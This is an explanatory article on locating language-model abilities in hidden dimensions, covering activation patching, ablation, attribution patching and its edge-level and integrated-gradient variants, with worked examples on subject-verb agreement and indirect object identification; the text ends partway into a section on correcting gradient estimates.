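# Attribution patching and sparse non-negative matrix factorisation: locating a language model's abilities in its hidden dimensions

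## What it means to locate an ability inside a transformer

Attribution patching and sparse non-negative matrix factorisation are two methods for finding which parts of a language model perform which tasks. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. As the model processes a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Attribution patching estimates how much each activation matters for one chosen task. Sparse non-negative matrix factorisation groups activations that tend to be large together. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

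Researchers use attribution patching and sparse non-negative matrix factorisation to support claims about where a model carries out a task, for example that it does arithmetic in a few thousand particular units and handles grammar in others. Each claim rests on an experiment, or an estimate of one, in which researchers change part of the computation and record what happens to the output. How far the claim can be trusted depends on the details of that experiment.

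### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Let r_i be the vector at one token position after layer i, a_i the output of that layer's attention block and m_i the output of its MLP block. Then, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

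r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix and gets one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary; the logits then fix the probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, each logit splits into contributions from the individual blocks, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. (It leaves aside a rescaling step, which researchers usually treat as a constant.)

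The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each token position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. Information can move from one token position to another only through attention. For the model to choose the right verb after "The keys on the table", some head has to carry over the information that "keys" is plural.

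The MLP block treats each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix that makes it several times wider, applies a nonlinear function g to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix that brings it back to its old width:

m = W_out · g(W_in · x)

Each entry of the wide inner layer g(W_in · x) is the activation of one MLP neuron. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, a column of W_out, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The Llama models discussed below use a gated version with a third matrix, but each activation still multiplies its neuron's column of W_out.

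"Hidden dimension" can mean either an MLP neuron or a single coordinate of the residual stream, and a model has far more neurons than coordinates. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 32 layers. They all share the same 4,096 residual stream dimensions, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Each layer has its own MLP block of 14,336 neurons, so the model has 458,752 in total. It also has 32 attention heads per layer, or 1,024 overall.

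Papers use "neuron" and "hidden dimension" carelessly. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a Llama model as having "4096 neurons per layer", but these are residual-stream dimensions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use "hidden dimension" for the width of both the residual stream and the MLP's inner layer. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for the outputs of the elementwise nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension", which is the usage worth copying. The distinction matters because the nonlinearity g acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes a single neuron a meaningful unit of the computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that no operation singles out one coordinate of the residual stream in that way. A high score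 for such a coordinate is therefore harder to interpret.

### Making an ability measurable

Grammar is too broad to test in an experiment, but subject-verb agreement is narrow enough. English requires "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". The noun nearest the verb is "table" both times, so a model that matched the verb to the last noun would get the plural sentence wrong.

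Two prompts like these form a minimal pair: they differ in one detail, and the detail changes the correct answer. Take the plural prompt as the original and the singular one as the alternative. The task metric, the single number that the experiment sets out to explain, is then

m = logit("are") − logit("is")

A model that has the ability gives a positive m on the original and a negative m on the alternative. Because m is the difference between two logits, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured m on prompts like "The keys to the cabinet" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers. It averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, or odds of about 32 to 1.

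Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give reasons for measuring the logit difference rather than accuracy or the probability of the right word. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so a component that produces a fifth of the effect can look useless, and one that happens to push the model past the threshold can look like the whole mechanism. Probability is continuous, but adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference is roughly linear in what each component adds to the stream, and it is unaffected by components that raise both verbs equally. However, when a model strongly prefers the wrong answer, almost any damage will pull the two logits together and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately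 as well.

A component that responds to one pair might be responding to keys in particular rather than to plurals in general, so researchers average over many pairs. Yao and colleagues searched for components on 400 pairs and tested them on 192 others; Arora and colleagues used 300 and 40 for each sentence type. Scoring in pairs also matters, because a model that always prefers the singular verb gets half of a balanced test right when each sentence is scored separately. The models that Yao and colleagues followed did this early in training. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, and by that measure none of these early models reached 2%.

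The alternative prompt also determines which components the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation reveals those that register the language. The two prompts in the agreement pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Components that register that a verb is due next therefore have similar activations on both prompts, and the experiment will miss them even if they are indispensable.

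Even a task as narrow as subject-verb agreement may not be a single ability inside the model. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) did an early study of single units in transformers, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. For each of several sentence structures, they took 300 prompts and set one unit at a time to the value it would have had if the subject were plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They concluded that GPT-2 had two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were next to each other.

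### Activation patching

The procedure that Finlayson and colleagues applied to single units now goes by the name of activation patching. To put an alternative value into the original run, a researcher

1. runs the model on "The key on the table" and stores its activations;
2. runs it on "The keys on the table" and notes the task metric;
3. runs it on "The keys on the table" again, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value and lets the rest of the computation continue from there;
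4. compares the metric with the one from step 2.

Pythia-1b is a clear example. Yao and colleagues overwrote the output of one of its 128 attention heads, head 7 in layer 13, with that head's output from the other prompt of each pair. The average metric fell from +3.48 to −1.25, which means the model now preferred the wrong verb on average. Swapping the subject itself would have taken the metric to −3.48, so overwriting this one head produced 68% of the full change.

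In the reverse direction, the researcher runs the alternative prompt, "The key on the table", replaces one activation with its value from "The keys on the table", and checks whether the model predicts "are" again. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, which tests whether a component's original value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They call the version in the numbered steps noising, which tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

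Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose the model writes "are" only if components A and B both signal a plural. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone changes nothing, because B still signals a singular. Now suppose that either signal is enough. Denoising finds both components, but noising finds neither, because when one is noised the other still signals a plural. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss whole classes of components without any sign of having missed them.

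Denoising can also mislead when the restored component is late in the model. Such a component has already received everything the earlier ones computed, so restoring it also restores the results of their work. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at the last token after the last layer recovers the right answer perfectly but doesn't show where the model computed it.

The distinction between necessity and sufficiency is less firm for agreement. "Is" after "key" is just as correct as "are" after "keys", so a patch that removes the plural from a sentence also installs the singular. Heimersheim and Nanda would classify the experiment on head 7 as a test of necessity if the patched sentence is the original, while Yao and colleagues report the same run as a measure of sufficiency. The useful information is how far the metric moved. A fall to zero means that the model has lost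 the information about number, and a fall all the way to the alternative's value means that it has taken on the other number.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution rather than restoring anything, and it does not require a second prompt. The meaning of the result depends on the value the researcher substitutes for that contribution.

| Intervention | Value written in | What a drop in the metric indicates |
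|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The model needs this component to be doing something other than nothing |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | The model needs the component to vary from prompt to prompt |
| Alternative-value ablation | The component's value on the alternative prompt | The model needs the detail in which the two prompts differ |

Alternative-value ablation is another name for noising. Zero ablation is the crudest of the three, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a component's value is always near 5, later layers come to depend on that value, and setting it to zero can break computations unrelated to the task. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score AI outputs in training, describes zero ablation as out of distribution "by construction", meaning that it puts the network into states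 it never normally enters.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what is constant across the prompts and removes what varies. If the set has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the average carries little information about grammatical number, so a completely successful ablation should bring the agreement metric to about zero. Replacing the activation with an alternative value that carries the wrong grammatical number should, if completely successful, bring the metric to −3.48. The same component can therefore produce a drop twice as large under one intervention as under the other, and percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers define 100% in the same way.

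In some studies, the kind of ablation makes little difference. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ablated the most important MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models and got similar results with all three kinds.

### What it costs to patch every neuron

Patching measures the effect of a component directly, so the obvious plan is to patch all of them. The trouble is that each patch needs its own forward pass, one complete run from prompt to logits. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP neurons each:

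80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neurons

That is 2.3 million forward passes for one minimal pair in one direction, or 688 million to average over 300 pairs. At a hundred passes a second, the single pair would take a little over six hours and the average about 80 days. These figures assume that each patch overwrites a neuron at every token position at once. Finding out whether the neuron matters at "keys" or at "table" requires patching each position separately, which on a five-token prompt would increase the 80 days to more than a year.

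Patching every neuron individually at each position becomes impractical for longer prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, an older model of similar size. Individual patching would also miss pairs of neurons that compensate for each other. Finding those requires patching neurons two at a time, and 2.3 million neurons form about 2.6 trillion pairs.

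Instead of patching every component in turn, attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients, per minimal pair. Because the results are estimates, Kramár and colleagues use them as a filter and then actually patch the top-ranked components.

### Three claims that "located here" can make

A researcher who says that grammatical agreement is located in a set of components might mean that the components are necessary for agreement, sufficient for it, or specific to it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

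Necessity means that the ability fails without the set. The test is to ablate the set and see what share of the metric disappears:

necessity = 1 − m(set ablated) / m(intact model)

Yao and colleagues selected 18 MLP neurons and one attention head from the 131,072 neurons and 128 heads in Pythia-1b. Mean ablation of these 19 components reduced the metric from 3.48 to 0.76, so the set is 78% necessary.

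A set is sufficient for an ability if the model keeps the ability with that set alone. Barez and colleagues measure this as the share of the metric that remains after everything outside the set is ablated. With a similar test, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B preserve nearly all of the agreement metric when the other MLP neurons are fixed at their mean activations. The test did not cover attention heads, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only relative to the other MLP neurons, not on their own.

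Yao and colleagues define sufficiency differently, because they found it hard to say what "everything outside the set" should include. They swap the set's activations between the two prompts, as with head 7 above, and find the 19 components 83% sufficient. The rest of the model keeps working during the swap, so this result shows that the components control the choice of verb in an intact model, but not that they could make the choice alone, as the word "sufficient" suggests. Yao and colleagues say they have not found the complete mechanism, and name another head and some neurons at the preposition that also carry the signal.

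Specificity means that other abilities survive when the set is removed. A set can easily be necessary without being specific. Yao and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP block at the subject's position damaged the model's output in general, not just agreement, and they left the block out of their analysis. A test of specificity therefore has to include tasks that the ablation should not affect. When Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one language task, accuracy fell by about 20 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. Barez and colleagues score specificity as the effect on the target task divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all control tasks. This score depends on the choice of controls. If agreement neurons also handled verb tense, testing them against arithmetic alone would not reveal it.

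Barez and colleagues write that a circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Scores on these criteria also depend on the prompts tested. The 19 components in Pythia-1b were 86% necessary for subject-verb agreement across one kind of relative clause, 73% on sentences from Wikipedia, and only 67% on the simplest sentences, which have nothing between subject and verb. They failed on sentences with an added adverb.

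### Two starting points

Attribution patching requires a task chosen in advance, minimal pairs of prompts and a metric. For each hidden dimension, whether an MLP neuron or a residual-stream dimension, it multiplies the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the metric, then ranks the dimensions by the result. Factorisation uses activations from many inputs and needs neither a task nor a right answer. It approximates the table of activations by the product of two smaller tables, which gives groups of dimensions. Barez and colleagues' survey covers factorisation under methods for extracting features and attribution under methods for discovering circuits.

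Attribution patching may rank 200 neurons highest for agreement without showing whether they perform one function or five. Factorisation may sort the same 200 neurons into five groups, but only patching or ablating a group shows whether it has anything to do with agreement.

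## Attribution patching: estimating every intervention from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates how much a patch would change the task metric without performing the patch. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the activation, and assumes that this rate is constant between the activation's original and patched values.

### The formula

Take one MLP neuron at one token position. Its activation is a_orig on "The keys on the table" and a_alt on "The key on the table". If everything before the neuron stays as it was in the original run and everything after it recomputes, the metric m depends on a single number, a. Noising the neuron moves that number from a_orig to a_alt. A Taylor expansion writes the result as the starting value plus a term in the size of the change, a term in its square, and so on. Keeping only the first of these terms gives

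m(a_alt) ≈ m(a_orig) + (a_alt − a_orig) × ∂m/∂a

where ∂m/∂a is the gradient at a_orig. The predicted fall in the metric, m(a_orig) − m(a_alt), is the attribution score:

s = (a_orig − a_alt) × ∂m/∂a

A positive score means that the neuron's original activation supports the right answer, and a negative score means that it works against it.

Some components produce a vector rather than a number. For an attention head's output, or for the whole residual stream at one token position, the formula applies to each coordinate j and the results are added:

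s = Σ_j (a_orig,j − a_alt,j) × ∂m/∂a_j

Each term of the sum is itself a score. For the residual stream, it is the attribution score of one dimension.

The method's error comes from the terms left out of the expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of it to nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component.

### Why one backward pass is enough

The differences a_orig − a_alt come from two forward passes, one on each prompt, with all activations stored. The gradients come from backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. In training, backpropagation computes the gradient of the error with respect to the model's weights, which requires computing the gradient with respect to every activation as well. Attribution patching keeps the gradients with respect to the activations.

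The computation starts at the logits and works backwards. Apart from the rescaling step, the gradient of logit("are") − logit("is") with respect to the final residual stream is the output matrix's vector for "are" minus its vector for "is". From there the gradient passes down one layer at a time. At each layer it picks up an extra contribution from the attention block and the MLP block, since a change in the stream also changes what those blocks compute. Let g be the gradient at the point where an MLP block adds its output to the stream, and let w be the output vector of one neuron in that block. Raising the neuron's activation by a small amount adds that amount of w to the stream, so the neuron's gradient is

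∂m/∂a = w · g

The same vector g therefore works for all 28,672 neurons of a layer in Llama 3 70B, and one backward pass computes g for every layer and token position.

A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so one minimal pair takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes, however many components the researcher scores. For 300 pairs on Llama 3 70B, that is 1,200 forward passes, or 12 seconds at 100 passes per second, compared with 80 days for patching each neuron. Scoring every token position separately adds almost no computation. In *Attribution Patching*, the write-up that introduced the method, Nanda (2023) made a similar comparison for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as the gradient estimate. He called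 the comparison "somewhat unfair", because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that mattered.

Because the estimate is linear, the scores of an MLP block's neurons sum to the score of the block's output, and the scores of an attention block's heads sum to the score of that block. Adding scores across layers, however, can count the same effect more than once. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 responds to the plural, and a neuron in layer 10 changes only because the first one did. Both scores count the same effect on the verb in full. So if the top 200 neurons held 90% of the total score, they would not necessarily account for 90% of the effect.

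### Three neurons

The following numbers are invented, but they show what the formula rewards.

| Neuron | Original activation | Alternative activation | Gradient | Attribution score | Score with zero as the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

Neuron A changes by 4 between the prompts, eight times as much as neuron B. But B's change has almost four times the effect on the verb, because later layers hardly use A, whose gradient is 0.1. Ranking neurons by how differently they respond to singular and plural would therefore wrongly put A first.

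Neuron C is the most active of the three, but its attribution score is zero because its value is 6 on both prompts. Its gradient is not zero, so the metric does depend on it. C might mark the first noun as the subject, so that a later attention head attends to that noun rather than to "table". In that case, removing C would make the head copy the wrong noun's grammatical number, and agreement would fail. The score of zero is still correct, because it estimates the effect of replacing 6 with 6.

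Whole stretches of a real prompt can behave like C. Nanda's example is indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in this field. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The alternative has "Mary gave the bag to" in the second clause and should continue with "John". The two prompts are identical up to the second clause, and each position can only attend to itself and earlier positions, so every activation in the first clause is identical too. These activations all score exactly zero, even though the first clause is the only place the model can get the name "Mary" from in the original prompt.

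Nanda regards this as the purpose of the method. A model does many things at once on any prompt, such as recognising that the text is English and that a name should come next. Comparing two closely matched prompts filters out what they share, so a researcher can study the one thing that differs. This is reasonable for a claim about how the model distinguishes the two prompts, but it leaves a serious gap in a claim that an ability is located in the high-scoring components, because a component can be necessary for the ability and still score zero.

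One remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to replace a_alt with zero. The formula then estimates zero ablation, and C moves from last place to first. Replacing a_alt with a mean gives an estimate of mean ablation, but the mean must come from more varied text than agreement prompts like these. Averaged over such prompts, C's activation is still 6, so its score is still zero.

### Which run supplies the gradient

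The researcher can take the gradient on either run. The gradient on the original run estimates the damage from noising, while the gradient on the alternative run, used with the same difference a_orig − a_alt, estimates the gain from denoising. In both cases a positive score means that the activation supports the right answer, but the rankings can differ completely.

Let A and B now be two activations that equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. If the model needs both, the metric might be m = A × B. The gradient with respect to A is then B, so A scores 1 by the gradient from the original run and 0 by the gradient from the alternative run. If either is enough, the metric might be m = A + B − A × B. The gradient with respect to A is then 1 − B, so A scores 0 on the original run and 1 on the alternative. The two gradients give different scores because noising and denoising themselves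 give different results, not because of approximation error, since both formulas are exactly linear in A when B stays fixed.

Published scores also differ in sign. Nanda subtracts the alternative activation from the original and takes the gradient on the alternative run. Kramár and colleagues subtract the original from the alternative and take the gradient on the original run, so a negative score marks a component whose replacement lowers the metric. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) does the same. Its scores for connections that start at "name mover" heads are therefore largely negative, even though these heads help the model on the IOI task by copying the right name into the output.

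### Where the method came from

Nanda began the project at the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, and later published it in a personal capacity, describing it as incomplete. The formula is older, and Kramár and colleagues point to work from 2016 onwards that used the same first-order estimate for pruning, which aims to find parts of a network that can be removed without much loss of performance. Nanda added the contrast between two prompts and used the resulting score to predict the effects of activation patching with little compute.

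He tested the forecast on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. It was good for the outputs of most whole blocks, the outputs of attention heads, and the heads' internal parts (the queries, keys and values from which a head computes its output). It was bad for the residual stream and the first MLP block.

The estimate works poorly on the residual stream because of layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length before each block. Making the vector 1% longer changes nothing after rescaling, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A single head's output is small and points in a mostly unrelated direction, where the gradient is informative. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, much of it along the direction where the gradient is zero. Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect close to the last layer, because so little of the model remained to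 add nonlinearity, and was surprised that it failed there too. His explanation for the first MLP block is less certain. In GPT-2 Small, that block seems to extend the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. Since there is no token halfway between "John" and "Mary", the gradient at one need not predict the effect of switching to the other.

These results come from one task in one small model. The residual-stream tests also replaced the whole vector, so they do not show how well the estimate works for a single dimension. The estimate should in principle work better for MLP neurons, because each is a small part of the sum. Kramár and colleagues tested neurons directly in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when the prompts are many and varied.

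Like Kramár and colleagues, Nanda treats the scores as a filter. He argues that missing an important component does more harm here than flagging an unimportant one, because real patching will expose the wrongly flagged component, but nobody checks the components with low scores.

### Scoring the connections between components

A list of important heads and neurons doesn't show which of them pass information to which. These connections can be tested because, in the residual stream, the input x_v of any later component v is a sum of the outputs of everything before it. Patching the connection, or edge, from u to v means replacing u's output only in the sum that forms x_v.

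Done by activation patching, this is even more expensive than patching components. Counting whole MLP blocks as single components and dividing each attention head into four, Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives more than 79,000 edges for Gemma 2 2B and more than 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 8B. Syed and colleagues scored edges with the gradient instead, a method they named edge attribution patching (EAP). In the sign convention used above, with z_u for the output of u,

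s(u→v) = (z_u,orig − z_u,alt) · ∂m/∂x_v

EAP takes the gradient at the receiving end of each edge. Because x_v is a plain sum, adding a small vector to the part that came from u has the same effect as adding it to x_v, so all the edges into v share one gradient, which the backward pass has already computed. The score of a component's output is then the sum of the scores of all the edges that leave it, including the edge straight to the logits, so EAP splits the ordinary score by destination.

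Syed and colleagues built a circuit by keeping the k edges with the highest absolute scores. They compared the result with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), then the leading method, which tests a model's edges by activation patching and removes those that make little difference. The three test tasks were IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and a "greater-than" task that depends on comparing numbers. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and Syed and colleagues treated these circuits as correct. For every cut-off, they plotted the share of the circuit's edges that a method recovered against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and one version of ACDC beat it on the third.

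It is surprising that EAP, which only estimates the results of activation patching, beat a method that uses activation patching itself, especially since EAP's scores on the documentation task agreed only loosely with the measured effects. One possible reason is that the test measured how well each method ordered the edges, not how accurately it estimated the sizes of their effects. Another is that the methods were judged against hand-made circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. If the original researchers overlooked an edge, any method that finds it is marked down. Syed and colleagues recommended at the time using EAP first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

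### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient describes how the metric changes near one point, and sometimes that point is uninformative. The clearest example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a metric ACDC's developers had recommended, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered run. The divergence is zero before any alteration and can never be negative, so the unaltered run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which gives every component a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other metrics.

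In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) avoid the problem with a method called EAP-IG. It borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining a network's output in terms of its input.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as before.
2. Take the embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input) and mix them in several proportions, for example a fifth of the original and four fifths of the alternative.
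3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each mixture and keep the gradients.
4. Average the gradients, and multiply the average by the full difference in activations between the two prompts.

With K mixtures, the score of an edge is

s(u→v) = (z_u,orig − z_u,alt) · (1/K) Σ_k ∂m/∂x_v (at mixture k)

In the toy example, if the activations A and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the mixture moves from alternative to original, B and 1 − B each average ½ over that path.

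| Metric | Score of A, gradient on the original run | Score of A, gradient on the alternative run | Score of A, gradient averaged along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B (the model needs both) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| A + B − A × B (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | ½ |

B scores the same as A throughout. In both cases, the averaged gradient divides the total change of 1 evenly between the two activations. In a real network, activations do not rise in a straight line as the embeddings mix, so the shares will not add up exactly to the total change.

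Averaging also has drawbacks. The first two columns each predict the result of a patch that a researcher could carry out, but the average need not. When the model needs both, noising A alone lowers the metric by 1, not by ½. EAP-IG's score is therefore better understood as a share of the credit than as a prediction of an experiment's result. The mixtures are also strange inputs. Syed and colleagues, who had already seen their estimates fail for edges that start at the embeddings, suspected that weighted averages of embeddings put the model in an abnormal state.

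In practice a handful of mixtures is enough. Sun uses five, following Hanna and colleagues, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. One variant mixes the stored activations of the two runs instead of the embeddings, and must do so separately in each layer. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, report that its compute scales with the number of steps multiplied by the number of layers. According to Arora and colleagues, plain EAP and EAP-IG with mixed embeddings were the two best attribution methods on that benchmark. They add that EAP-IG with a single step still differs from EAP, because EAP takes its gradient at the original input. Two papers that both report "attribution scores" may well, therefore, have evaluated the gradient at different points.

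### Choices that change the ranking

Several other decisions affect which components come out on top, and papers do not always report them.

The formula gives a neuron a separate score at every token position, so researchers who want one number per neuron have to combine them. If a neuron scores +0.8 at "keys" and −0.7 at "table", the sum is 0.1, which makes the neuron look irrelevant, but the sum of the absolute values is 1.5, which may rank it near the top. Nanda found that the choice made little difference for heads on the IOI task, where each head has most of its effect at one position. This may not hold for neurons, or for tasks whose evidence is spread over a long prompt.

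Ranking components also requires a choice between signed and absolute scores. GPT-2 Small contains heads, known as negative name movers, that lower the logit of the right name. Ranking by signed score puts them at the bottom, below thousands of heads and neurons that do nothing, while ranking by absolute score puts them near the top. Signed scores are suited to finding components that support the right answer. Absolute scores are better for finding every component that affects the choice between the two answers, but the "top 200 neurons" will then include some that worsen the model's performance.

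Effects can also cancel when they are averaged over prompt pairs. A neuron that scores +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the other half has a mean of zero, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair before averaging. However, this also stops errors in the estimate from cancelling, so a neuron with nothing but noise gets a positive score. Kramár and colleagues also found a few neurons that matter only for one particular name. Averaging over many names makes these neurons look unimportant, with or without the absolute value.

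Averaging scores over a task's prompts can also hide differences between groups of prompts. Sun used EAP-IG to score the edges of Gemma 2 2B on addition, separately for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths, from one to eight digits. The edge rankings fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell in a different group from those with the longer number second, and the model's accuracy on the two could differ by more than 20 percentage points. The number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same, and Sun found only one group with a looser threshold.

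Even sensible metrics can weight prompts differently. Kramár and colleagues report results for the log probability of the right token, and note that the logit difference might have made attribution patching look better because it is linear in the logits. If "are" and "is" are the only likely next words, the gradient of the log probability of "are" equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of "are". This factor is 0.03 on a prompt where the model gives the right verb odds of 32 to 1, and 0.4 on a prompt where p is 0.6. An average of log-probability scores therefore counts the second prompt about thirteen times as heavily as the first, and the top of the ranking will reflect more of what the model does when it is unsure.

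The choice of alternative prompt probably matters most. In an IOI pair from Kramár and colleagues, the original prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the alternative replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so that no name occurs twice. In Nanda's pair, the giver changes to the other name already mentioned, so a name occurs twice in both prompts. A component that only registers that some name has occurred twice has the same value on both of Nanda's prompts and scores zero, but it can get a high score on the pair with Ashley. The two experiments can therefore produce different lists of important components, even though the model and the original task are the same.

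Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or how the prompt was altered could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Some alterations also seemed to push models into states they do not normally enter. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a token with a comparable one, as both IOI pairs do, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of alternatives. A looser contrast does not necessarily make the estimate much worse. When Kramár and colleagues paired two unrelated snippets of text, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the components with the largest patching effects. But such snippets differ in topic, grammar and almost everything else, so a high score could come from any of these differences.

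## When the gradient estimate is wrong, and how it is corrected

Attribution patching extends a straight line from one point on a curve. Its error for a component is the gap between the line and the curve at the patched value:

E = Δ − Δ̂

Here Δ is the change in the task metric when a researcher really patches the component, and Δ̂ is the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. (For noising, Δ̂ is the attribution score with its sign reversed, because the score counts a fall in the metric as positive.)

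Suppose a component's activation h is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, and the metric is max(0, h − 1). The metric is then 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative.

| Patch | True change | Gradient at the start | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising: put 3 into the alternative run | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Noising: put 0 into the original run | −2 | 1 | −3 | +1 |

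The function is flat between h = 0 and h = 1, so the gradient at 0 doesn't reflect the slope at higher values of h. Unlike in the earlier A × B example, the true effects of noising and denoising are equal and opposite here, so the two estimates disagree only because both are approximations.

The estimate of 0 does more harm than the estimate of −3, because it puts the component at the bottom of the ranking, where nobody will check it. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on false negatives, components with large true effects but small scores.

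### Saturation, cancellation and downstream curvature

Flat regions are common in attention. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Suppose a head divides its attention between "keys" and "table", and let z be the score for "keys" minus the score for "table". The weight on "keys" is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 8 the weight is 0.9997 and the head is saturated, meaning that small changes in z barely affect the weight. If a patch to the key vector takes z from 8 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at z = 8 predicts a fall of only 0.003.

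Kramár and colleagues saw this in Pythia-12B, on a prompt pair about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. The gradient estimate ranked many queries and keys with large true effects far too low, and many of these were the ones whose patches shifted attention the most.

The estimate can also be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The direct effect comes from what the component adds to the final residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from how it changes what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is 90% too low. Kramár and colleagues examined the three MLP neurons that plain attribution patching had most underestimated among those whose estimates they could correct. For two of them, the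 direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 times for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain its error.

A neuron's output passes through the later layers, where every softmax, normalisation step and activation function can make the metric's response nonlinear. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is therefore a poor guide to the curvature of the whole metric. Zhang and Wang compared the two for MLP neurons, using the value that enters the activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the gradient estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

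### Repairing the backward pass

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, was an early repair aimed at saturation and cancellation. For queries and keys, it calculates the patched attention weights exactly and starts the linear estimate from there:

Δ̂ = Σ_j (patched weight_j − original weight_j) × ∂m/∂weight_j

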